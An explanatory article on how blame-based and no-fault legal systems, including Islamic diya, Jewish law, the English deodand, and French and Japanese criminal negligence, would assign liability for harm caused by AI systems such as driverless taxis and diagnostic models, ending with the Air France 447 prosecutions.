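# Blame-based and no-fault legal systems, and who answers for harm caused by AI

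## Fault, accident and harm caused by a machine that learns

Liability law for AI-caused harm determines who must pay, and who may face punishment, when an artificial intelligence system injures someone. In a blame-based system, courts look for a person or firm whose carelessness caused the injury and order that party to pay. In a no-fault system, a fund or an insurer pays the injured person, and nobody has to find a wrongdoer. The leading example is New Zealand, which has run a no-fault scheme for accidental injuries since 1974. Many countries combine the two, for instance by using a blame-based system for road accidents and a no-fault system for injuries at work.

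AI strains the blame-based approach because a system that has learned its behaviour from data can injure someone even when everyone behind it was careful. Those people are usually the developer (the firm that builds the system), the operator (the firm that runs it or offers it to others) and the user, who relies on it. The system cannot be a defendant. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law treats AI as an object, like a car or a dog, wherever it has ruled on the point. The law either attributes harm by an object to a person or treats it as an "act of god", the legal term for an event that is nobody's doing.

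### Civil and criminal liability

In a civil case the injured person, the claimant, sues a defendant for money. Most injury claims belong to tort, the part of civil law that covers wrongs other than broken contracts. In a criminal case the state prosecutes the defendant in order to punish. Pollock pointed out in *Pollock on the Law of Torts* that one act can lead to both kinds of case, under different rules of procedure. The standard of proof also differs. In England and America, a claimant has to show that the defendant was more likely than not careless, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. So a driver can be acquitted and still owe damages for the same collision.

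Civil claims and criminal prosecutions both usually depend on fault, meaning intention or carelessness for which the law holds a person answerable. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Criminal negligence is carelessness that the state punishes as an offence, usually after a death or an injury. In many countries, a prosecutor has to show a worse lapse than a claimant would. A pure accident is harm that happens even though everyone involved took the care the law requires.

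Under the common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that adopted its system, nobody has to compensate the victim of a pure accident. Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the rule its best-known wording in *The Common Law* (1881): "loss from accident must lie where it falls". Someone trampled by a runaway horse pays their own medical bill unless there is a reason to make another person pay, and for Holmes that reason was normally blame.

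Holmes was arguing against lawyers who believed that people act at their peril and must pay for whatever damage follows. He thought this view set no limit on liability. If a rider must pay because he spurred the horse that ran a man down, he could as well pay because he mounted it. Holmes also thought the view unjust, since nobody chooses a consequence he cannot foresee. He thought it bad policy too, because people have to act, the public gains from most of what they do, and moving a loss from one blameless person to another costs money without an obvious benefit. He considered whether the state could become "a mutual insurance company against accidents" and spread each citizen's mishaps over all the others, but dismissed the idea partly because private insurers would do it better and more cheaply. That objection is about cost rather than justice, and New Zealand's legislators later took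 the opposite view.

### The ladder of liability rules

Lawmakers have found reasons other than fault to shift a loss from the injured person to someone else. Their rules can be ranked by how much the injured person must prove.

| Rule | What the injured person must prove | What frees the defendant | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved fault | The injury, its cause, and the defendant's carelessness | A lack of proof of carelessness | The careless defendant or that defendant's insurer |
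| Presumption of fault | The injury and its cause | Proof that the defendant took proper care | A defendant who cannot prove care, or the insurer |
| Strict liability | The injury, its cause, and any further condition in the rule, such as a defect in a product | A few narrow defences; proof of care does not help | The party that the rule names, such as a manufacturer or an animal's owner |
| No-fault compensation | That the injury is of a kind the scheme covers | There is no defendant | A fund or insurer, with money from levies, premiums or taxes |

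In principle, a defendant who was careful is not liable under either proved fault or presumed fault. The two rules give different results when evidence is scarce. Claimants harmed by an AI system will often have little evidence, since the developer and the operator hold the test results and the logs. Holmes discusses an early English case, Weaver v. Ward, that applied a rule similar to presumed fault. One member of a militia had shot another during an exercise. The court would excuse the shooter only if he was "utterly without his fault", and it expected him to set out the circumstances that showed this.

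Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sets out the Australian version of strict liability for products, which borrows heavily from the European Union's Product Liability Directive. A claimant must show that the product was less safe than the public may generally expect and that this defect caused the injury, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. The usual justification is economic. Manufacturers know most about the risk, can do most to reduce it, and can spread the cost of injuries over all buyers through the price. It is hard to say whether a single wrong answer makes a learned system defective, and a claimant who cannot prove a defect gets nothing under this rule.

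Writers sometimes call strict liability "no-fault liability", which makes it easy to confuse with no-fault compensation. A claimant under strict liability still needs a defendant with money or insurance, whereas a claimant under no-fault compensation has nobody to sue, and any dispute is about whether the scheme covers the injury.

A blame-based system still recognizes that accidents happen, and modern criminal codes rarely abolish the idea of accident, which is very old. Holmes quotes a lawyer in a medieval English case who gave the example of an archer shooting at targets. If the bow shakes in his hands and the arrow kills a man, that is no felony, but if it only wounds him, the wounded man can sue. Forty years later a judge agreed and added the example of a tiler who unwittingly kills someone with a stone. On this view, the criminal courts would treat the event as an accident and the civil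 courts would still order payment. Holmes himself doubted that the civil law was ever so harsh, and thought that the old judgments, read closely, rested on blame. Countries differ in how readily their prosecutors and courts find carelessness after an injury, and in whether somebody must pay when they find none, and a country can be severe on one of these points and mild on the other.

### How careful people can build a system that injures someone

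Older AI programs followed rules that their developers wrote, so a harmful output could usually be traced to a bad rule and whoever wrote it. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, contrasts these programs with machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data. Developers supply very many examples, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs come close to the right ones. Nobody writes the rule by which such a system labels one scan "clear" and another "suspicious", and nobody can simply read that rule from the system afterwards. Even the developers often cannot say why it produced a particular output.

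New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. Farrar (2026) notes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that nobody at City Hall had written code telling it to say so. The city could still have been careless in testing the chatbot or in deciding that it was ready.

Testing lets a developer estimate how often a model will err, but not predict which cases it will get wrong. Suppose that doctors miss 120 of every 1,000 tumours and a model misses 80. If a hospital switches to the model, 40 fewer patients in every 1,000 with tumours will be diagnosed late. Its managers also know before the first scan that the model will miss about 80 tumours in every 1,000, but not which ones. The developer can make the model refer low-confidence scans to a doctor, which will catch some of these tumours, but not those the model misses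 with high confidence. Some of the 80 may be patients whose tumours a doctor would have seen. The switch leaves those patients worse off, but they would have difficulty proving negligence because the model misses fewer tumours on average than doctors do.

### The responsibility gap and the reply to it

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for a growing class of machines nobody can justly be held responsible for the outcome. On his account, people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual shows who had control. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, its operator answers for the results, and if it does not, the manufacturer does. This does not work for a machine that learns, because no manual can describe behaviour that the machine has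 yet to acquire.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Another is a program for spotting lung cancer cells, whose designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias says this was the best they could do, so blaming them for a false alarm would be unjust. Having a specialist check every result would not make sense either, because the program was meant for places that had no specialist. Matthias adds that a known error rate is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because it does not guarantee against errors.

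Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after delivery, as the lift does. Many systems now in use change only when updated, and their developers decide which version to release. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which hides a difference between them. Fair blame may require control, but a strict liability rule can make a manufacturer pay without it. In his own example of a blameless loss, a Mars vehicle falls into a hole while a technician steers it from Earth, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance.

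The usual reply is that people still choose to build, test and deploy the system. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could do nothing at that moment but knew the risk before setting off, and people who take a risk answer for it. Similarly, whoever puts a driverless car on the road cannot foresee the particular collision but knows that collisions happen. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) spreads responsibility more widely, holding designers responsible for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they place the system, and operators for verifying what it does.

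Practising lawyers say something similar. Matthew Lavy led the drafting of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a 2026 statement of the current law. At its launch, he said that in real life "there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI", the Law Gazette reported.

The reply is that fault will often lie in the decision to deploy the system, even if there was none at the moment of injury. Holmes gives the example of an owner who takes an unruly horse into a busy place to break it in. The owner may be unable to control the horse once it bolts, but was careless to bring it there. A firm that releases a badly tested system is in much the same position.

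The comparison fails when a system is safer than what it replaces. The driver with epilepsy could have been safer by not driving, but a hospital that adopts a model that misses fewer tumours has already taken the safer option. The handbook chapter also makes an odd choice of first culprit in the occupant of the driverless car, since someone riding in a driverless taxi has done little more than a bus passenger. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm, and Lavy acknowledged a question about harm that follows a reasonable deployment without negligence.

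In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener finds an abundance of responsibility where Matthias found none. Kiener's central example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to shrug off the death, and the parents can demand an account of what happened. Kiener argues that after a fatal crash of a driverless vehicle, the engineers, testers, compliance officers and others whose work contributed to it would all owe such an account. That may well be right, but an explanation does not compensate anyone for financial loss, and Kiener distinguishes this moral duty from strict liability in law.

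Sometimes people are to blame, but it is hard to establish who did what. The handbook chapter gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the design was poor. AI systems also involve many people. Under a rule that requires proof of fault, an injured person can lose either because nobody was careless or because the evidence does not show who was.

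Lawyers disagree about whether any of this calls for new law. The Law Commission's paper, quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, raises the possibility of harms for which "no natural or legal person is liable". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the general rules of tort are as ready for AI as they were for earlier inventions. The two positions partly address different questions. Under the common law, the victim of a pure accident bears the loss, which looks like a gap only to someone who thinks that another party, or the public, ought to pay.

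### Three test cases

Three invented cases make the rules easier to compare. The pedestrian case is designed to be a pure accident. A driverless taxi that met every approval condition kills a pedestrian who was not a customer, and investigators find no carelessness.

In the missed-tumour case, a hospital uses a diagnostic model that is more accurate on average than doctors. The model wrongly classifies a patient's scan as clear, so cancer treatment starts late. Because the patient was already ill, a claimant has to separate the harm caused by the delay from the harm caused by the disease. It is unclear whether the hospital was careless in choosing or supervising the model.

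In the chatbot case, a user suffers psychiatric but not physical injury after long exchanges with a chatbot. That difference matters a great deal under rules that deal mainly with bodily harm. Cause is harder to prove than in a collision, because a person who spends long hours with a chatbot may already have been unwell. It is again unclear whether the developer or the operator was careless.

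## Laws that require payment for every accidental death

Under the common-law rule that Holmes defended, the family in the pedestrian case gets nothing from anyone who was careful. Under Islamic law, Jewish law and the old English law of deodands, a death or an injury could cost somebody money or property even though nobody had done wrong. All three had exceptions, though their best-known maxims sound absolute, and a driverless taxi would fall close to several of those exceptions.

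### Accidental killing in Islamic law

The basic rule comes from the Qur'an (4:92). Someone who kills a believer by mistake must free a slave, or fast for two months if that is impossible, and must pay the dead person's family compensation, called diya and usually translated as blood money, unless the family waives it. The fast is an act of atonement, but a court can enforce the diya.

Classical jurists divided killings into intentional, quasi-intentional (an intended blow that was unlikely to kill) and mistaken. Their standard example of a mistaken killing, or khata, is a hunter who shoots at an animal and hits a person. The victim's family is owed diya (blood money) whether or not the hunter took reasonable care. Liability depends more on whether he killed directly. A person whose own act kills is liable even without intending harm, but someone who only creates a danger, such as a well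 that another person later falls into, is liable only if digging there was wrongful. The Mejelle, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, makes much the same distinction in Articles 92 and 93.

The hunter's 'aqila, the male relatives on his father's side, normally share the debt and pay it over three years. Where an army pay register existed, jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the four main Sunni schools, made the men on the hunter's register pay instead of his relatives. If there was no 'aqila, or it could not pay, many jurists required the public treasury to pay.

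Some deaths fell outside the scheme. According to a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, there is no liability for injuries done by animals or for deaths in wells and mines. Jurists read the saying narrowly. A rider could be liable for harm done by his horse, and most schools made owners pay for crops their livestock ate at night, when the animals should have been penned. But if an animal escaped despite proper care and hurt someone, the victim usually bore the loss, as under the common law.

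### Iran's penal code

Iran codified these rules in its 2013 penal code, available in English in the Iranian Judiciary's *Islamic Penal Code* (2016). *Traditions and Innovations* (2025), a chapter on the code, explains that Iran treats the diya rules as divine law, which can be interpreted but not abolished.

Under Article 292, a killing is a pure mistake if the killer was asleep, insane or a minor, or if the killer intended neither the harm nor the act against that person. The code's example is again the hunter. Carelessness moves a killing into the quasi-intentional class (Article 291), which is where a death caused by bad driving would normally belong. The class decides who pays:

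- A careless killer pays personally, within two lunar years (Articles 462 and 488).
- For a pure mistake, the male relatives on the father's side pay in equal shares, a third each year for three years (Articles 463, 468, 488 and 489). Only sane adults who can afford it have to contribute (Article 469).
- If there are no such relatives, or they cannot pay, the killer pays, and if the killer cannot pay either, the treasury does (Article 470).

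The relatives are not liable if the only proof is the killer's own confession (Article 463), presumably because one person could otherwise put the whole family in debt by confessing. The treasury pays from the start if nobody can identify the killer or if the victim died in a crowd crush (Article 487). It also pays when an officer kills someone on duty while following the regulations (Article 473).

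The head of the judiciary sets the amount of diya each year (Article 549). *Diya (blood money) applicable in the current Iranian year 1404* (2025), by the Tehran firm Nouraei & M. Mostafavi Law Offices, gives 16 billion rials for the year from March 2025. *Azad Shushtari Hanged for Inability to Pay Bloody Money in Murder Case*, by Iran Human Rights, gives 21 billion rials (about €10,700) for the following year, a rise of 31% in rials. The sum rises by a third if both the act and the death fall in one of the four sacred months (Article 555). The diya for a woman is half that for a man (Article 550), but a state fund for bodily injury makes up the difference (Article 551).

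The code devotes almost as much space to exceptions as to the duty to pay. Nobody is liable for a death not attributable to anyone's act, such as one in a natural disaster (Article 500), or if a hurricane throws one person onto another (Article 502). A doctor who was not negligent owes nothing (Article 495), which would matter in the missed-tumour case. An animal's keeper is liable only if at fault, but keeping an animal that one cannot control counts as fault (Article 522). So Iranian courts start from a rule of payment without blame, but will still often have to decide whether somebody was careless.

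### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Saudi Arabia enacted a civil code in 2023. Article 120 of the English text, the Saudi Ministry of Investment's *Civil Transactions Law* (2025), makes people liable for harm they cause by fault, which is close to the ordinary blame-based rule. For death and bodily harm, Article 142 leaves the amount of compensation to Sharia, the body of Islamic law. Because Article 142 covers only the amount, it is unclear whether a careful person who kills someone owes diya under the civil code, or only under the uncodified Sharia rules that Saudi judges also apply. The old maxim about animals now has much less force, because Article 130 makes an animal's custodian liable for the harm it does unless the cause was beyond the custodian's control.

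Emirates 24/7 reported in 2011 that the Saudi judicial authorities were tripling diya for an accidental death to 300,000 riyals ($80,000) for a man and half that for a woman. The older rates listed in the Philippine Consulate General in Jeddah's *Qisas and Diyya or Blood Money* also vary by religion. The family of a Hindu man received 6,666 riyals, a fifteenth of the amount for a Muslim man. Because these amounts depend on the victim's sex and religion, they do not measure what the family has lost.

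The standard diya in the United Arab Emirates is 200,000 dirhams, about $54,000. Taylor Wessing's *Diya in the UAE* (2022) traces the sum to Federal Law No. 9 of 2003. The rules on whether a family can get more have changed. Article 299 of the old UAE civil code barred combining diya with other compensation unless the parties agreed. Diya could therefore act as a cap, though some courts awarded more, according to *UAE Civil Code reform*, a briefing by the law firm Kennedys. A new code, Federal Decree-Law No. 25 of 2025, came into force on 1 June 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *New UAE Civil Transactions Law Updates Requirements for Corporate Practice*). Under its Article 259, a court may add compensation for financial and moral harm that the diya does not cover. Kennedys expects claims for lost earnings, financial dependency and long-term care.

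The new code keeps the classical distinction between direct and indirect harm. In the English copy of the *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law* (2025), Article 247 requires a person who causes harm directly to make it good "without any condition". A person who causes harm indirectly is liable if there was wrongdoing or intention, "or the act led to the harm". Read literally, those last words would make fault unnecessary for indirect harm too. The English version of the old code has "and" instead of "or", which would make fault necessary, so the exact Arabic wording matters. Article 249 frees from liability anyone who proves that the harm had an external cause beyond their control, such as a sudden accident or an act of God.

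In reported cases, people ordered to pay diya have often also been found at fault. In one decision published by the UAE Ministry of Justice (2020), an appeal court sentenced a driver to two months in prison, suspended his licence and ordered him to pay 100,000 dirhams in diya for each of two people killed. Emirates 24/7's *Doctor to pay 20% diya in pregnant woman's death* reports that the country's top court upheld an order for an emergency doctor to pay a fifth of the diya, after a lower court had found that he and other staff did too little to save the patient. The Philippine consulate likewise says that Saudi payments depend on the percentage of responsibility. When courts divide diya by degree of fault, it works much like negligence damages based on a fixed tariff.

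### The forewarned person and the goring ox

The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law compiled around 200 CE, has a rule that sounds stricter than anything in the Gulf codes. A person is "always forewarned", whether acting by mistake or on purpose, awake or asleep, and so pays in full for blinding someone's eye or breaking someone's dishes (Bava Kamma 2:6). The Talmud, the later commentary on the Mishnah, applies the rule to a man who is blown off a roof by an unusual wind and lands on someone. He pays for the injury itself, but not for pain, medical treatment, lost time or humiliation (Bava Kamma 27a).

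Medieval authorities disagreed about how far this went. The Tosafists, commentators working mainly in France and Germany, exempted a person who acted under complete compulsion. They relied on a case in the Jerusalem Talmud about two sleepers. If a man lies down next to someone who is already asleep, he is liable for any harm he does in his sleep, but the first sleeper is not. Nachmanides, writing in thirteenth-century Spain, rejected the exemption. On his reading, Jewish law almost never accepts pure accident as a defense, at least for injuries and property damage.

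The "always forewarned" rule does not require payment for accidental deaths, so it would give the family of a dead pedestrian no money. The biblical response to an accidental killing was exile to a city of refuge, and Numbers 35 forbids the killer to pay to avoid it. The Talmud also frees the killer from paying damages.

The word "forewarned" comes from the law of oxen. When an ox with no record of goring gores another animal, its owner pays half the damage, up to the value of the ox. After witnesses have testified to goring on three separate days, the ox is forewarned and its owner pays in full (Bava Kamma 1:4 and 2:4, following Rabbi Judah's count). An ox that kills a person is put to death either way, but the owner pays a ransom to the family only if the ox was forewarned (Bava Kamma 4:5). The rabbis disagreed about whether taking care should free an owner from liability. Rabbi Judah would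 have freed the owner of a forewarned ox that was properly guarded, but Rabbi Eliezer thought the only way to guard such an ox was to slaughter it (Bava Kamma 4:9).

### The deodand

From the Middle Ages, English law made a thing that killed someone forfeit to the Crown as a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". A coroner's jury valued the thing, and the owner usually paid that sum and kept it. The owner's innocence was no defence. In the first lecture of *The Common Law*, Holmes cites a book of about 1530 for the rule that if one man kills another with a third man's sword, the sword is forfeit even though its owner did nothing wrong.

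More property was forfeit if the object that killed someone was moving. William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* that if a man fell to his death while climbing a cartwheel, only the wheel was forfeit, but if a moving cart ran him over, the Crown could also take the cart and its load. He noted that juries had grown uncomfortable with the rule and often named a trifling object, or a small part of a larger one, as the cause of death.

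Railways brought back large deodands. On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western Railway train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading, and nine people died. The coroner's jury treated the deaths as accidental but still set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and trucks. This was a new kind of cost for a railway company, because it depended on the value a local jury put on an engine and had little to do with how carefully the company had run the line.

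In the summer of 1846, Parliament abolished the deodand and passed the Fatal Accidents Act, which gave families a general right to sue for damages when a relative was killed by a wrongful act. Before then, families normally had no civil claim for a death, and they had no right to the money paid as a deodand. Under the Act, they could sue only if the dead person could have sued had they lived, which usually meant proving fault. The Act therefore did not help families who lost someone in a pure accident.

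### The pedestrian case

Writers who apply these old rules to machines mostly compare the machines to animals. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed in *Robots as Animals* (2009) that courts should treat robots much as they treat domesticated animals. Kate Darling's *The New Breed* (2021) makes a broader case for the same comparison and draws on the ancient laws about oxen. Daniel Nevins's 2019 responsum, a formal answer to a question of Jewish law, considers whether people are responsible for what machines do on their behalf. He wrote it for the law committee of the American Conservative Jewish movement. None of these works binds a court. The Iranian articles on the causes of liability and the Saudi and Emirati chapters on harmful acts contain no rule for self-driving cars, so any result for the taxi is an inference from rules about drivers, animals and machinery.

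The choice of comparison matters most in classical Islamic law. If the taxi is the operator's tool, like the hunter's arrow, the operator has killed directly and diya is due without any carelessness. If the taxi is more like an animal that has slipped its rope, the old maxim applies and nobody owes anything. The comparison with a tool fits the taxi better, because a firm designed and tested its behaviour, and nobody designs an ox.​​​​​​​​

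Article 504 of the Iranian code covers a situation very close to the facts. Nobody is liable if a skilled driver who is obeying all the regulations and driving at a safe speed loses control, without fault, and hits someone who was not allowed to be there. Otherwise, "the driver shall be liable." A note extends the rule to other devices. So the result may depend on where the pedestrian was. Her family gets nothing if she was walking on a motorway closed to pedestrians, but the article appears to require payment if she was on a crossing, even though the driving was faultless.

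It is less clear who would pay. The taxi has no driver, and its passenger has no control over it. The operator would most likely pay, since a note to Article 14 allows diya claims against a company whose conduct caused the harm. Article 526 may also support a claim against the operator. In the Persian text, if the direct actor lacked will or understanding, only the person who indirectly caused the harm is liable. (The Iranian Judiciary's English version reverses this, apparently through a translation error.) But the article was written for human actors such as small children, and a court might not extend it to software. A company also has no father or sons, so it has no 'aqila to pay on its behalf. The operator would have to pay, and if it could not, the only possible backup would be the treasury. If the court instead attributed the death to nobody's act, the family would receive nothing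 under Article 500.

In the Emirates, the operator would argue that it had only put the taxi on the road, so any harm was indirect, and that the collision was a sudden accident under Article 249. The family could more easily claim under Article 271, a separate rule that imposes a form of strict liability on people who control machinery. If they succeed, they can now ask for their other losses as well as the 200,000 dirhams. Saudi Arabia has a similar rule, Article 132, for things that need special care.

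The two historical rules would do little for the family. Under the ox rule, the authorities would destroy the taxi after a first death, and the owner would owe no ransom. A taxi's record is also hard to define. The rabbis counted the gorings of a single ox, but a thousand taxis may run the same model, so a collision in one city is a warning about all of them. Under the deodand, the operator would pay the taxi's value to the Crown.

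### Whether this is already no-fault compensation

Payment without blame by a treasury or a group of relatives looks a lot like no-fault compensation, and for the treasury the comparison is partly right. When someone dies in a crush in Iran, the family receives an amount fixed in advance, from public money, without having to name a wrongdoer, which fits the definition of no-fault compensation. The state fund that tops up the diya for women is also a pool of public money.

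The 'aqila differs because its members pay only when a relative has killed somebody, so the victim's family must still identify a killer and prove the cause of death. This makes it more like a liability insurer, but a rather poor one, because its members pay no premiums, cannot exclude a reckless relative and may have no more money than he does. The Hanafi version based on the army register was probably a better pool, since it brought together men with a regular income.

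Diya and New Zealand's scheme also differ in what they pay for. Diya is a fixed sum for a death or an injury, and the standard amount is the same whether the dead person supported five children or nobody. New Zealand's scheme pays for treatment and replaces part of lost earnings. The Emirati reform brings diya closer to the family's actual loss, but it does so through a court claim against a defendant, which makes it less like a no-fault scheme.

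The treasury's role is also narrow. In Iran it pays when the killer is unknown or has no money, and in a few other listed situations. A driverless taxi is easy to identify and its operator is probably solvent, so the pedestrian's family could rarely claim from the treasury. The older Islamic principle that a direct killer owes diya even without fault is more useful to them, but it is still unsettled whether that principle applies to a company whose software was driving.

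## How a fatal accident becomes a criminal negligence case

Diya and the deodand could cost a careful person money, but criminal punishment normally requires fault. In France and Japan, a prosecutor who charges someone over an accidental death has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the death. Prosecutors there bring such cases after plane crashes, derailments and failed surgeries, where an American family would more often just sue. French courts can convict a company of killing by negligence, while Japanese courts almost always need a named person as the defendant.

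### Involuntary homicide in France

The French offence is *homicide involontaire*, involuntary homicide, which English-language newspapers usually translate as manslaughter. An individual risks three years in prison and a fine of €45,000, according to *Les infractions en droit pénal spécial*, a pocket guide to French criminal law. A government reply published by the Assemblée nationale distinguishes a second form, for manifestly deliberate breaches of a specific safety rule. A driver who commits manslaughter risks five years and €75,000, according to the official site Service-Public. *Loi 2025-622* (2025), which created a separate offence of road homicide, raises the maximum to ten years and €150,000 with two or more aggravating circumstances, such as ignoring an officer's order to stop.

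A prosecutor must first identify a duty, which can be a specific safety rule or the general duty to be careful. Under Article 121-3 of the French criminal code (Legifrance, *Code pénal*, 2022), the court then decides whether the defendant took normal care, given their job, skills, authority and means. So it compares an airline's head of training with a competent head of training, and a start-up's only engineer with a competent person who has similar resources. The general test does not list foreseeability and avoidability separately, but the comparison covers both, because a competent person guards only against dangers they could have foreseen, and only with precautions that exist.

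The link between the carelessness and the death must be certain, but it need not be direct. Several people's carelessness can each be a cause of the same death. The extensive case law on this is a poor guide to new cases. Mayaud (2006) observed in *La loi Fauchon du 10 juillet 2000 après plus de cinq ans* that the decisions are hard to reduce to simple propositions because the circumstances are often similar but never identical.

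The Fauchon law, a reform of July 2000, treats individuals and companies differently. An individual who indirectly caused a death is now guilty only if there was a manifestly deliberate breach of a specific safety rule, or a serious fault that exposed others to a grave risk the individual could not have been unaware of. A company is still guilty if its governing bodies or representatives, acting on its behalf, were careless in the ordinary sense, even if the same lapse would not be enough to convict the manager responsible. The maximum fine for a company is €225,000, five times the maximum for an individual.

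An engineer who trains a driving model, or a manager who approves its release, would usually be an indirect cause of a later crash. French law therefore makes the firm the more likely defendant in a prosecution over an AI system.

### Professional negligence in Japan

Article 211 of Japan's penal code punishes people who cause death or injury by failing to take the care their work requires. The maximum penalty is five years in prison or a fine of one million yen. "Work" covers almost any activity that a person does regularly and that can endanger others. Careless driving used to fall under Article 211, but since 2014 a separate statute has covered it, with a maximum of seven years in prison.

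Japanese courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, whether the defendant could and should have avoided it, and whether the lapse caused it. The best-known cases against senior managers have failed on foreseeability. In 2005 a speeding commuter train derailed on a curve in Amagasaki, and 107 people died. In 2017 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of three former presidents of the railway company because they had no particular reason to single out that curve as dangerous. In March 2025 it upheld the acquittal of two former Tokyo Electric Power executives over deaths linked to the Fukushima nuclear accident, finding that they could not have foreseen so large a tsunami. Prosecutors had declined to charge any of these men, but citizens' panels, which can overrule prosecutors, forced both trials.

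A developer who knew only a model's overall error rate could raise a similar defence.

Criminal responsibility in Japan traditionally belongs to natural persons, as Matsumiya (2021) explains in *自動運転をめぐる刑事法的諸問題*, an article on criminal law and automated driving. Courts can punish companies only under special provisions, which typically make an employer liable alongside an employee, and Article 211 has no such provision.

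In the leading case on manufacturers, a wheel came off a Mitsubishi lorry in Yokohama in 2002 and killed a woman walking with her two children. Mitsubishi had known of earlier failures of the same part and had not recalled the lorries. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two managers responsible for quality, who received suspended sentences. Prosecutors could not charge the company itself with the death.

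Matsumiya would treat the developer of a driving program in much the same way. The developer's staff may be guilty if they carelessly overlooked a defect, or if they left the program in use after enough accidents to justify a recall. The article also counts firms that supply map data and officials who fail to step in as possible defendants, but a prosecutor would have to show what each defendant could have foreseen.

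### The crash of Air France flight 447

The fullest example of a failure shared between automation and people comes from aviation. On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the flight almost to the second. The captain left the cockpit at around 2:02 Universal Time. At 2:10:05 the airspeed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the external tubes used to measure airspeed.

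The automation worked as designed. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, notes that the flight control system rejected the bad data, gave control to the pilots and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The two startled co-pilots then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, which means the wings no longer produced enough lift, and they never recognized the stall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was already falling. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and all 228 people on board died.

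According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, both companies had recognized the probes' deficiencies before the crash and had begun modifying aircraft two days earlier, on 30 May.

Searchers needed two years to find the flight recorders on the ocean floor, and the criminal case took much longer. In serious French cases, investigating judges gather evidence and decide whether to order a trial. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), they closed this case in August 2019, but families and pilots' unions appealed, and in May 2021 a higher chamber sent both companies to trial for involuntary homicide.

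At the end of that trial, the prosecutors themselves asked for an acquittal, and dozens of relatives walked out (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Acquitted over 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2023). The court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023. Ten days later the prosecution service appealed, saying it wanted to allow the appeals procedure to run its full course (Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026). By the end of the second trial, in November 2025, the prosecutors wanted a conviction and the maximum fine (Aviacionaldia, *Air France and Airbus face off in court over pilots role*, 2025).

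On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France and fined each €225,000. That is a few minutes of either company's revenue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). That September, another Paris court fined the airline Swiftair the same amount over a 2014 crash, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026).

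The conviction is not final, because Airbus and Air France both announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal matters. Airbus (2026) pointed out that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at the first trial, but left out that the prosecutors at the second trial had asked for a conviction. According to Airways, the court will review the law, not the facts, and can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial.

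### Why the two courts disagreed about causation

The courts largely agreed about carelessness. In 2023 the presiding judge found four negligent acts by Airbus, including failing to order replacements for a type of probe involved in earlier scares and failing to combine reports from several airlines. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) counts one negligent act by Air France, and Firstpost's *France* counts two. In both accounts, the negligence concerned what the airline told its pilots about the problem. But the judge held that "a probable causal link isn't sufficient", and the court found "no certain causal link" (DW's *France* (2023)).

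The appeal court published its own list of faults in *Les fautes retenues* (2026):

- Airbus designed a cockpit display that gave no general message explaining where the failure came from.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It rated the probe failure "major" instead of "dangerous", so the European regulator did not order corrective action and the aircraft stayed in service.
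- It was slow to warn airlines.
- Air France did not train its crews properly for this situation.
- It made too little use of its own crews' reports of repeated icing incidents in 2008 and 2009.

Each of these, the court held, contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation in which 228 people died.

Both courts therefore required certainty, but they disagreed about whether a better informed and better trained crew would have saved the aircraft. The first judge thought that reminding pilots of the earlier incidents might have improved the flight's chances, which was not certain enough for a conviction. The appeal court was more confident. Experts had told it that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, and it rejected the defence's argument that the pilots' errors had broken the chain of causes. It reasoned that the companies' failures had caused the crew's confusion.

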